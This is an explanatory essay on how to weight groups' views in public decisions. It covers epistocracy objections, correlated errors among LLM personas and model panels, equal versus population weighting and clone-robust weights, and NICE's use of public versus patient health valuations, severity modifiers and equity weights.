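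Estlund argues that a subset of educated people chosen to match the whole population in race, class and gender could still contain more people with biases that nobody can measure or has thought of. In his view, a reasonable suspicion of such biases is enough to defeat the proposal, because political power must rest on reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept. In the town, many health professionals may work in hospitals and overrate them, and balancing the group by age and gender wouldn't correct this.

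The same argument counts against other claims to special insight. Estlund applies it to the idea that victims of injustice know best what justice requires, since their experience could distort their judgement as well as inform it. A council that used the argument against professionals therefore couldn't give patients extra weight for their experience of illness, though it could still do so because of what they have at stake.

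In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens generalise the problem as one of selection bias. Choosing voters by observed competence often also selects for traits that make them less likely to vote correctly.

Brennan responds that voting ages fail Estlund's test too. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a particular seventeen-year-old is competent, and an adult electorate may have hidden biases, such as a willingness to leave debts to the young. He concludes that a good voter exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, and less unjust than letting incompetent people decide. His later paper, *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, argues that some forms of epistocracy avoid the objection and that the case against the others depends on doubtful empirical assumptions.

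Brennan thinks the simulated oracle is one of the forms that avoid giving advantaged groups more power. It keeps each recorded group at its population share, but it can't correct for unrecorded traits, so Estlund's suspicion still applies.

Cooke's method offers a partial answer for factual questions. If hospital staff overrate mergers, their estimates for earlier mergers should be too optimistic, which will lower their scores. But this kind of test can't show whether an expert cares too little about patients who can't drive.

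### Simulated experts who make the same mistakes

The log-odds formula assumes that advisers err independently. Personas that run on one model share its training data, so they can make the same errors, and a prompt that describes a surgeon gives the model no surgical experience. Suppose the four weaker advisers in the worked case are personas that always give the same answer. Their combined weight of 1.62 exceeds the expert's 1.39, so they outvote the expert whenever their answer differs. Accuracy falls to 60%, compared with 80% from following the expert alone. Even if the four give one shared answer on only 3% of questions and are independent on the rest, following the expert alone is more accurate.

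People can also make the same mistakes, for example when they rely on the same misleading report. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Analysts can restore independence by considering only cases with the same evidence, but where that evidence is misleading, most people will probably be wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem across different models. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

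n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, n is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise n above about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted if the judges had been independent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Choosing models from different developers helped little, because models from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

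Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. The models were similarly accurate on this task, so weighting them could change little. On two related tasks, where the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, accuracy weights still made no difference. Kohli also tried a method that, like Q, infers skill from patterns of agreement. It scored 70.7% on the main task, worse than a simple majority, and did slightly better than the majority on one of the other tasks.

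Three personas on one model can be worth little more than one adviser. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, prompted GPT-5.5 Chat to act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, who debated whether a text supported a claim. Across six sets of questions, the correlation between errors ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 for the advocate and the domain expert, and from 0.29 to 0.98 for the skeptic and the advocate. By Kohli's formula, the three personas were worth between 1.1 and 1.4 independent votes. The debate may have raised these correlations, but rewriting the prompts didn't solve the problem. In a separate test, the model answered 49 of 120 questions wrong under every version of the prompt.

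Other studies found similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that deliberation among three copies of a model was no more accurate than pooling that model's separate estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares pooling such groups' answers to averaging one person's repeated guesses, which helps less than averaging different people's guesses.

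Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so newer models could make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of those mistakes in common.

In principle, weights could take these correlations into account. Ji's skeptic made partly different mistakes on some sets of questions, but under majority rule the other two personas could outvote it. A larger weight for the skeptic might preserve the information in its answers. Kohli tested weights based on correlations and found them unstable. They closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one task and did worse than a simple majority on another. For the clinic, ten simulated doctors from one model should start with roughly the weight of one. Waiting-time records from a town that has already merged its clinic would probably add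 more information than ten more simulated doctors.

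## Giving every viewpoint equal weight

Giving each person equal weight is the familiar democratic standard. It means weighting each group by its share of the population, which puts average support for the merger at 57%. Giving each group or viewpoint equal weight puts average support at 53%. This second rule needs more defence, because a group with 2% of the town's population counts as much as each of the others.

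One argument for equal weights is that they protect small groups. If every regular patient switched from opposing the merger to favouring it, total support would rise by 8 percentage points under population weights and by 33 under equal weights. The council would also have less to argue about, because it wouldn't need a stakes ratio, a test of competence or a count of each group's members.

Equal weighting depends more than population weighting on knowing what each small group thinks, and Wu and Bodhwani point out that finer groups may each have far fewer respondents. Suppose a random survey of 1,000 residents reaches 900 people who rarely use the clinic, 80 regular patients and 20 professionals. The typical sampling error in average support (its standard error) is 1.5 points with population weights and 3.4 with equal weights, mainly because equal weighting lets the 20 professionals determine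 a third of the result.

### Hearing each argument once

The case for equal weight is stronger when the aim is to lay out arguments. *Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) argues that democracies can represent discourses as well as people. A discourse is a shared way of making sense of an issue, including assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and how they relate to one another. In the town, people might see the clinic as part of local life in one discourse, judge health care by medical results in another, and focus on public money in a third.

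One person can hold several of these viewpoints at once. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a government employee who prefers one party's platform on moral grounds but votes for its rival for fear of losing their job to budget cuts. The vote reflects only the fear, but a forum that represents discourses can also include the moral preference.

Dryzek and Niemeyer's main argument is that policies improve when critics can attack them from every side, and that whether an objection is sound doesn't depend on how many people hold it. If the last bus back from the hospital leaves before evening appointments end, that is a problem whether one patient mentions it or fifty do. They would even include a viewpoint that nobody holds, as the Catholic Church did when it appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints.

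Proportional representation can also make a discussion worse. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group polarization, the tendency of a group that leans one way to move further that way as it talks. A panel of 20 residents that mirrored the town would have about 18 people who rarely use the clinic, one or two regular patients and probably no health professional. Dryzek and Niemeyer also cite an experiment in which a message's influence depended more on how often people repeated it than on how many people presented it. A summary of simulated views can account for this by stating each argument once, however many personas make it.

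Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest using Q methodology to find the discourses. Participants rank 35 to 60 statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then reduces their rankings to a few typical patterns, and the people who best match each pattern can represent it. A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses, one of which favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The two people who best matched that discourse were a student who called herself a nonpartisan atheist and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. Quotas for age or occupation would have been unlikely to group them together.

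The method gives researchers a lot of power, because they choose the statements and interpret the patterns. Dryzek and Niemeyer propose taking the statements from ordinary political language, asking citizens to check plain descriptions of the results, and letting people who share a discourse pick their own representative. They acknowledge that different methods may find different discourses.

Dryzek and Niemeyer propose who should be heard but leave open how the forum should decide, whether by vote or by consensus. They see no justification for giving each discourse a veto. A council could therefore accept their whole argument, give every discourse equal time, and then hold a referendum with one vote per resident.

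### Equal weights in prediction

Equal weights have a surprisingly good record in prediction. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared ways of predicting an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several indicators. Regression finds the weights that best fit past cases. The equal-weight method puts all the indicators on the same scale, reverses any for which a higher score predicts a lower outcome, and adds them up. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in three of these comparisons, where 1 would be perfect.

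| Outcome | Cases | Indicators | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students' later ratings by staff | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time and better than regression twice. Dawes says regression weights are unstable in small samples and need at least 15 or 20 cases per indicator to do better than equal weights. The psychiatric study had 78 cases per indicator, and the Illinois study had 9.

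Economists have similarly found that a simple average of forecasts often beats a combination with carefully estimated weights. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) gives the formula for the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. The formula requires the variance of each forecast's errors and the covariance of every pair, a measure of how far their errors move together. For thirteen forecasts, that means estimating 91 numbers from past errors. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights from limited data.

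Suppose two unbiased forecasts of waiting times have independent errors with variances of 4 and 5. The best weights are 5/9 and 4/9, which give a combined variance of 2.22, compared with 2.25 for equal weights, so estimating the weights can improve on equal weights only slightly. Estimated weights do better than equal weights only if the first forecast's estimated weight falls between 0.50 and 0.61. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens just over a quarter of the time when the analyst has ten past errors for each forecast, and about three quarters of the time with a hundred.

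Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights are optimal exactly when the sum of a forecast's error variance and its error covariances with all the others is the same for every forecast. In the example, these sums are 4 and 5, so equal weights are close to optimal. They also tested blends of equal and estimated weights on forecasts of American stock returns from thirteen predictors. For forecasts one month ahead, the best blend was usually close to equal weights, and it beat both equal weights and estimated weights used alone. At one and two years, methods based on optimised weights did best.

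More sophisticated methods may not gain much either. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that learned to combine two forecasting models beat their simple average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a different explanation, that the usual statistical tests are poor at telling sets of weights apart. Random variation in the underlying forecasts can hide even large differences caused by the weights, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that the weights don't matter.

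### Why good predictions don't settle fairness

The council can use the actual waiting times to check which weights gave the best forecast, but no later event will show whether patients deserved a third of the weight. Being unsure of the right weights isn't a reason to weight each group equally either, since the council could just as easily default to weighting each person equally.

Dawes notes that his findings also depend on the indicators not being negatively correlated. If two indicators are uncorrelated, totals that give the first twice the weight of the second correlate at 0.80 with totals that use the opposite weighting, so the choice makes little difference. If the indicators correlate at −0.8, the two sets of totals have a correlation of zero. Ratings from groups with opposed interests can be negatively correlated like this, and those are the cases in which people argue about weights.

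Dawes describes one policy dispute that equal weights helped to resolve. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what mattered and identified three criteria: stopping a person from firing back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The bullet chosen this way stopped people more effectively than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

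However, the ratings for serious injury and risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Weighting the three criteria equally therefore gave two thirds of the total weight to what was in practice nearly one criterion. If the researchers had merged the two, stopping power would have counted for half instead of a third.

### Splitting a group changes the result

The same problem is the main objection to giving every viewpoint equal weight. Suppose the council divides regular patients into those under and over sixty-five, and both groups support the merger at 20%. Each of the four groups now has a quarter of the weight, and average support falls from 53% to 45%. The result has changed from a majority in favour to a majority against, even though nobody has changed their mind.

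| Groups | Average support, equal weight per group |
|---|---|
| Original three groups | 53% |
| Patients split into two | 45% |
| Patients split into three | 40% |
| Professionals split into doctors and nurses | 60% |

In every row, the new groups have the same opinion as the group they came from, and the population-share total stays at 57%. If the council kept splitting the patients, the equal-weight total would approach 20%.

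This weakens the claim that equal weights avoid disputed judgements, because the council still has to decide how many groups there are. A census can count the town's patients, but it can't settle how many kinds of patient there are. Equal weights also protect small groups only if someone has listed them. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) study a similar problem in tests of AI systems, where several nearly identical tasks can dominate an overall score. They observe that equal weights can reflect an assumption about similarity, such as the assumption that all the items are equally different from one another. In the four-group version of the town, this would mean that younger and older patients differ as much as patients and professionals do.

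Adding a near-copy of an option can also change which option wins. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) describes an election in which 62 voters prefer candidate A and 38 prefer B. If a near-copy of A enters and A's supporters split 28 to 34, B wins with 38 votes. Under the Borda rule, a copy can instead help the original candidate. If a copy of B enters and every voter ranks it just below B, B wins 69% of its comparisons with other candidates and A wins 62%, so B is elected.

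Standard preference training, which resembles the Borda rule, has the same weakness. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding near-duplicate answers to the training data can significantly change the scores the method learns. Their alternative gives less weight to answers that resemble others. In a test on a single prompt, with language models also acting as the raters, duplicates affected the alternative much less. This method protects against duplicate answers, but duplicate groups of people would need a separate remedy.

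### Merging similar views

A simple remedy is to combine groups with the same view. If both patient groups support the merger at exactly 20%, combining them brings the total back to 53%. But estimates for two groups will rarely match exactly, so someone has to decide how close they must be to count as a match. With a threshold of 5 points, a group at 18% matches one at 22%, which matches one at 26%, but the groups at 18% and 26% don't match.

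Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, argue that generative AI makes thresholds even less reliable. It can easily produce thousands of versions of one claim, from close paraphrases to loosely related arguments, with no clear line between copies and independent views.

Merging by level of support also ignores people's reasons. Patients might oppose the merger because of the journey, and shopkeepers near the clinic because they would lose customers. Merging these groups could drop one of their arguments from a summary meant to include them all.

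### Weights that resist copies

Berriaud and colleagues start with a measure of distance between views. For a given threshold, their method links all views that are within that distance of each other, then puts two linked views in the same class if they are linked to the same other views. In the simplest version, every class gets the same weight, split equally among its members. To avoid relying on a single threshold, the method repeats this for every threshold from zero to a chosen limit and averages the weights.

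Suppose the two patient groups support the merger at 18% and 22%, the distance between them is the gap in support, and the highest threshold is 20 points. At thresholds below 4 points, the groups count separately and the total is 45%. At thresholds from 4 to 20 points, they share one weight and the total is 53.3%. The first range covers a fifth of the thresholds, so the average across all thresholds is 51.7%. This is much closer to the original 53.3% than the 45% that plain equal weights would give.

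The result still depends on the designer's choices. If the limit were 40 points, professionals and people who rarely use the clinic would also share a weight at some thresholds, because their support differs by only 20 points. The total would then be 48.3%, which reverses the majority. Berriaud and colleagues want the measure of distance to be transparent and agreed upon, but their method doesn't supply one.

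Berriaud and colleagues' method limits what someone can gain by flooding a system with copies. In a small simulation, they added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26 posts. The variants took up nearly half of the feed under equal weights, but only about as much as a few independent posts under their method. To gain more, an attacker would have to write messages that were really different from one another.

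The feed also contained six similar posts from independent users, and the method reduced their weight too, because it can't distinguish a coordinated campaign from genuine agreement if the posts look alike. This does little harm when the aim is to list the arguments, since readers need to see each one only once. It matters much more in a decision, where six people independently reaching the same view is a reason to give that view more weight.

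### Fixing the groups in advance

The council could fix the groups before anyone sees the answers and use the same groups for later decisions, as with a stakes ratio. It then couldn't respond to an unwelcome 53% by splitting the patients. But councillors who know the town can probably guess what patients think, so they could still choose groups that favour the result they want on the clinic.

The council could reduce its own influence further by taking the groups from a Q study of residents' views on health care in general. The number of groups would then depend partly on how residents ranked the statements, but researchers would still choose the statements and decide how many patterns to keep. Two councils could follow this procedure honestly in the same town, and one could settle on three groups and report 53% while the other settled on four and reported 45%.

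## Whose values count in health technology assessment

For decades, public bodies that pay for medical treatment have been choosing whose preferences count. Before a health service funds a new medicine, an agency often carries out a health technology assessment (HTA), an evaluation of whether the treatment is worth its cost. In England, the agency is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and the National Health Service (NHS) must fund the treatments NICE approves. NICE compares treatments as different as a migraine drug and a cancer drug, so it needs someone to rate how bad illnesses are on a common scale.

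### From a questionnaire to a QALY

NICE prefers to measure adults' health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It has five questions, on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version, the EQ-5D-3L, offers three answers to each question, and the EQ-5D-5L offers five, from "no problems" to "extreme problems". A value set converts the answers to all five questions into one score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead.

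The scores in a value set come from interviews. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Bray and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 interviews with adults who matched the British public in age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. The method, called time trade-off, finds the number of years in full health that a person considers exactly as good as a longer time in poor health. Someone who considers seven healthy years as good as ten years with severe pain gives that state a value of 0.7. States that people consider worse than being dead get negative values. The questionnaire has five questions with five possible answers each, which makes 3,125 possible states, so the researchers included only 102 of them in the interviews and used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

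Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by this score, so five years at 0.5 make 2.5 QALYs. If a treatment costs £10,000 more than existing care and raises a patient's score from 0.5 to 1 for one year, it costs £20,000 per QALY gained. In a report on severe conditions, NICE gives its standard limit from April 2026 as £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY.

### Why it matters who answers

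People who live with an illness usually rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it do. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) adds that the gap is widest when people rate their own current health. Mental illness may be an exception, because people who have experienced it sometimes rate it as worse than the general public does.

Suppose the public values a condition at 0.5 and patients value it at 0.7. One treatment cures the condition and costs £12,000 for each year of benefit. Another extends patients' lives without changing their condition and costs £20,000 for each extra year.

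| | Public's value, 0.5 | Patients' value, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained per year of cure | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cost per QALY of the cure | £24,000 | £40,000 |
| QALYs gained per extra year of life | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cost per QALY of the life extension | £40,000 | £28,600 |

With the public's value, the cure is below NICE's limit and the life-extending treatment is above it. Using the patients' value reverses both results. Neither group's values are therefore better for patients in general, because the public's values favour patients who could recover and the patients' own values favour those who will stay ill.

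### NICE and Sweden

NICE requires value sets to reflect the preferences of a representative sample of the British public, measured by a method that makes people choose between outcomes. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) instead preferred valuations by people who have the condition, in guidelines of 2003 and 2017 that *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) quotes. TLV has since proposed repealing the 2003 guidance, in a consultation that closed on 20 February 2026. Most of the agencies that Brazier and colleagues discuss favoured the general public's valuations, as NICE does, although Australia, Canada and Scotland also accepted people's valuations of their own health.

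Researchers must choose whether to survey patients or the public, and also whether to ask people to rate their own health or a state described to them. A Swedish team built a value set by asking about 46,000 members of the general public to value their own current health. Some respondents were ill, so the value set drew on experience of illness without the team having to recruit patients.

The drawback is that severe states are rare. About 40% of the Swedish respondents were in full health, only 0.1% had extreme problems with mobility, and none were in 95 of the 243 states that the three-level questionnaire can describe. Brazier and colleagues estimate that finding 200 people in a state that affects 0.02% of the population would require screening a million. The people who suffer most may also be the least able or willing to take part, which would make severe states look milder than they are.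 Asking someone with a terminal illness to imagine trading years of life for a return to full health also raises ethical problems.

### The case for patients and the case for the public

Helgesson and colleagues reviewed 82 articles that argue for using either patients' values or the public's. The most common argument for using patients' values is that patients know what the illness is like. Members of the public read a short description and tend to concentrate on what they would lose. They may picture the shock of going blind and overlook how people later learn new skills and find new things to enjoy. They may also miss differences between severe states. A healthy person may think partial paralysis is about equally terrible with or without loss of speech, but the difference is enormous to someone who lives with either.

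Defenders of public values reply that adaptation can also hide a loss. Some patients feel better because they have become skilled at using a wheelchair. Others have lowered their expectations, forgotten what full health was like, or avoided admitting how ill they are. If health includes what a person can do, losing the ability to walk remains a loss even for someone who no longer minds. Brazier and colleagues suggest that society may want to count the new skills but not the denial, though a single score from a patient combines them. Counting all adaptation could also be unfair, because patients who worked hard to adapt would be measured as benefiting less from treatment.

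Another argument for using the public's values is that the public is more impartial. Patients have an interest in getting their own condition treated, while most members of the public don't know which illnesses they will have. Helgesson and colleagues answer that patients tend to give their own health higher values than the public does, which makes treatments that improve it look less worthwhile. This is true of cures but not of treatments that only extend life, because a higher value makes each extra year count for more. Patients who wanted such a treatment would have a reason to rate their health highly, although the review gives no evidence that they do so deliberately.

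The taxpayer's claim is that people who pay for a health service should decide how it spends the money. Helgesson and colleagues consider this irrelevant to the accuracy of a value set, since it concerns who should influence policy and not how bad an illness is. For the same reason, they reject the argument that a particular source of values would benefit patients. They also point out that value-set interviews don't ask the public how to spend money. Each respondent imagines being in a health state, and the result is an average of these guesses. The taxpayer's claim is therefore a better reason to let the public set the health budget, or decide which patients get priority, than to let it rate an illness that few of its members have had.

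Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are the more accurate source overall because patients are better informed, but they don't regard the question as settled. They disclose that one of them had previously published a value set based on people's own health. Their conclusion depends on what counts as a health state. If a health state is only what the illness feels like to the patient, no outsider can correct the patient's rating, but if it includes lost opportunities, an outsider sometimes can.

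Brazier and colleagues favour a compromise in which the public supplies the values after learning more about life with the illness. In one study, members of the public gave rheumatoid arthritis higher values after listening to recordings of patients describing how they had adapted to it. In another, fifteen people discussed their valuations as a group without hearing from patients, and their values did not change significantly. Information from patients may therefore matter more than discussion, though both studies were small. Brazier and colleagues caution that moving closer to patients' values doesn't prove that people are better informed. They also consider giving decision-makers two results, one using the public's values and one using patients' values, but this would need two cost limits and a rule for cases where the results conflict.

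### NICE's new value set

On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would adopt Rowen and colleagues' value set, as Lamb (2026) reported for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. The old value set used interviews from the early 1990s. NICE's *Case for adopting the new UK EQ-5D-5L value set* argues that the population, health care and public awareness of illness have changed since then, and that the old sample may no longer represent the public.

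Researchers published a replacement value set for England in 2018, but NICE did not recommend it because independent reviewers had concerns about the data and the modelling. For the new study, a team with no part in the research checked the interviews at set points and tried to reproduce the results. Patients and members of the public helped to shape the study, but the values came from the representative sample.

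In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) estimated how the change would have affected 39 past decisions. They replaced the old scores in the cost-effectiveness models behind those decisions with new ones, using a survey of 50,000 people who had completed both versions of the questionnaire. They kept everything else in the models the same.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
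|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Non-cancer, extends life | 11 | Up in 7, down in 4 | Down in 7, up in 4 |
| Non-cancer, does not extend life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

This pattern occurs because the new value set raises most scores and raises the low ones most. Suppose the score for a severe state goes from 0.40 to 0.58 and the score for a mild one from 0.70 to 0.78. A treatment that moves someone from the severe state to the mild one now gains 0.20 QALYs a year instead of 0.30, a third less. An extra year of life in the mild state now counts as 0.78 QALYs instead of 0.70, or 11% more.

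The study doesn't isolate the effect of whose values NICE used. The two value sets came from different respondents, but they also used different valuation methods and statistical models, and the questionnaire had changed. NICE's *The EQ-5D-5L* explains that people in the new study were less willing to give up years of life to avoid poor health, but that changes in the questionnaire and methods also contributed to the results. Both value sets came from the general public, so comparing them doesn't show what would happen if NICE used patients' values. Isolating that effect would require asking patients and the public the same questions and analysing their answers with the same model.

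The effect on patients is also uncertain. The treatments that did worse were for conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, and about a fifth of NICE's medicine appraisals are of this type. NICE's *Impact of adopting the EQ-5D-5L value set* predicts no significant harm to access. Most of these treatments gain few QALYs, so a modest price cut can greatly reduce their cost per QALY. Lamb reports that the ABPI checked 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines. The ABPI represents the companies that would have to cut their prices, and NICE relies partly on confidential prices that outsiders can't examine. Biz and colleagues add that their 39 decisions may not represent NICE's work as a whole.

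### Giving some patients' health more weight

A value set reflects whose opinion of an illness counts. Agencies can separately decide whose health counts for more by applying multipliers, which economists call equity weights, to the QALYs that some patients gain.

Since 2022, NICE has used a severity modifier based on the QALYs that people with a disease are expected to lose to it under existing care. The number of QALYs lost is the absolute shortfall, and that number as a share of the QALYs they could expect without the disease is the proportional shortfall. NICE applies whichever measure gives the higher weight.

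| Weight on QALYs gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 95% |

Suppose a disease reduces a young adult's expected QALYs from 20 to 7. The absolute shortfall of 13 gives a weight of 1.2, although the proportional shortfall is 65%. If an elderly patient's expected QALYs fall from 5 to 0.2, the absolute shortfall is 4.8, but the proportional shortfall of 96% gives a weight of 1.7. Using both measures avoids systematically disadvantaging one age group, as either measure alone would. With a weight of 1.7, a treatment can cost up to £59,500 per unweighted QALY and still meet the £35,000 limit.

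NICE set the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 partly by limiting the total extra weight. It had previously given extra weight to treatments that extended life for people close to death, and it spread roughly the same total over severe conditions in general. The weights did not come directly from a survey of how much priority people want severe illness to have. A council could similarly derive stakes weights from a guarantee it had already chosen.

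In 2025, NICE commissioned a public dialogue in which 30 people spent up to ten hours learning about the modifier and discussing it. Many agreed that severe illness deserves priority, but they found the cut-offs and weights arbitrary, and some asked for a sliding scale. A condition with a proportional shortfall of 94% gets a weight of 1.2, while one at 95% gets 1.7. Many also changed their views when they learned that paying for a new treatment displaces other NHS care. After that, many wanted NICE to use the modifier only occasionally, for highly effective treatments. Several objected to basing QALYs on the general public's values and wanted patients' views used instead.

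*Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* (Hayes, Radu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 990 people chose between health gains for groups with different shortfalls. Respondents considered a condition severe from a proportional shortfall of about 50% and very severe from about 65%, compared with NICE's thresholds of 85% and 95%. They valued gains for the most severely ill at about 1.7 times gains for people with a 20% shortfall. This is close to NICE's top weight, so respondents differed from NICE mainly over who should receive it. The ABPI, whose members would benefit from a wider modifier, funded the survey.

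Other countries build severity into the cost limit instead, which has the same effect as weighting the QALYs. According to Hayes and colleagues, the Netherlands uses limits of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 per QALY for three levels of proportional shortfall. The limit for the most severe category is four times that for the mildest eligible one, a much steeper scale than NICE's.

People's priorities also depend on whether they are thinking about themselves or about everyone. Participants in NICE's dialogue cared more about quality of life than length of life, yet the new value set favours treatments that extend life. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* attributes this kind of tension to differences in the questions. People imagine their own health in value-set interviews, while in studies of priorities they consider how a health service should divide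 its resources. Someone who would give up few years of life to avoid pain can, without contradiction, still want the NHS to concentrate on relieving pain.

### The Atkinson formula

Equity weights can also favour people in deprived areas, who tend to live shorter and less healthy lives. A common method is the Atkinson social welfare function, which adds up people's health but gives less credit for gains to those who already have more of it. A small health gain for someone in the most deprived group then has this weight, compared with the same gain for someone in the least deprived group:

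weight = (H_least / H_most)^ε

H_least and H_most are the expected lifetime health of the least and most deprived groups, and ε (inequality aversion) measures how much society dislikes health inequality. If ε is 0, everyone's gains count equally. Skarda, Lomas and Cookson (2026), in *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy*, calculated lifetime health in England in three ways from the same 2018 data, comparing the most and least deprived fifths of neighbourhoods.

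| Measure of lifetime health | Most deprived, years | Least deprived, years | Weight, ε = 1 | Weight, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted life expectancy | 66.37 | 77.63 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Years without disability | 53.36 | 69.36 | 1.30 | 13.77 |
| Years in good health | 51.43 | 69.96 | 1.36 | 21.69 |

An inequality aversion of 10 is close to the 10.95 that an earlier survey estimated for the English public. At that level, raising the ratio to the tenth power turns a moderate difference between the measures into a more than fourfold difference between the weights. A person who has decided how much inequality matters morally could therefore still get a weight of 5 or 22, depending on the technical choice of which measure is used.

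The two larger weights come from measures that count a healthy year in full and a year with a disability as zero, the same as being dead. Skarda and colleagues prefer the quality-adjusted measure and propose a correction for the others, which scores healthy years at 0.95 and unhealthy ones at 0.60. This correction reduces the weight based on good health from 21.69 to about 4.8. It worked well on English data, but they had not tested it elsewhere.

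Even the quality-adjusted weight depends on a value set, because someone had to rate the illnesses that reduce a deprived group's lifetime health. The choice of whose values to use therefore affects both the size of a health gain and the weight that multiplies it. NICE announced in 2025 that it would measure how treatments affect health inequality but would not apply equity weights to the results.

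### Separate weights for each group

Some evaluations publish their result under several groups' values rather than choosing one group's. They use multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option on several outcomes, multiplies each score by a weight for that outcome's importance, and adds up the results. *Evaluating an integrated care pathway for frail elderly patients in Norway* (Islam, Ruths and colleagues, 2021) compared usual care with a programme that gave each patient a coordinator and involved their family doctor early. The weights came from a survey of between 122 and 180 people in each of five groups, one of which was partners and other informal carers.

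| Outcome | Patients | Partners | Professionals | Payers | Policy makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment of life | 0.249 | 0.273 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.243 |
| Psychological well-being | 0.175 | 0.184 | 0.167 | 0.155 | 0.149 |
| Physical functioning | 0.178 | 0.107 | 0.124 | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Social relationships | 0.110 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.117 | 0.144 |
| Resilience | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
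| Continuity of care | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.128 |
| Person-centred care | 0.047 | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| Cost | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 0.035 |
| **Total score, new programme** | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.730 | 0.733 | 0.730 |
| **Total score, usual care** | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.682 | 0.678 | 0.682 |

The new programme scored higher overall with all five groups' weights, even though payers gave cost more than three times the weight that partners did. It did better on every outcome except continuity of care. The result for patients would reverse only if continuity had more than 80% of the total weight, and no group gave it more than 13%.

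This agreement is weaker evidence for the programme than it looks. None of the differences in the eight outcomes was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and all five totals used the same outcome data, so errors in those data would push every group's total in the same direction. The programme also significantly reduced patients' sense of control over their lives, which was not among the eight outcomes. When Islam and colleagues added it in a further analysis, with weights from a different method, the programme still came out ahead. But the choice of outcomes left the clearest harm out of the main result, whichever group supplied the weights.

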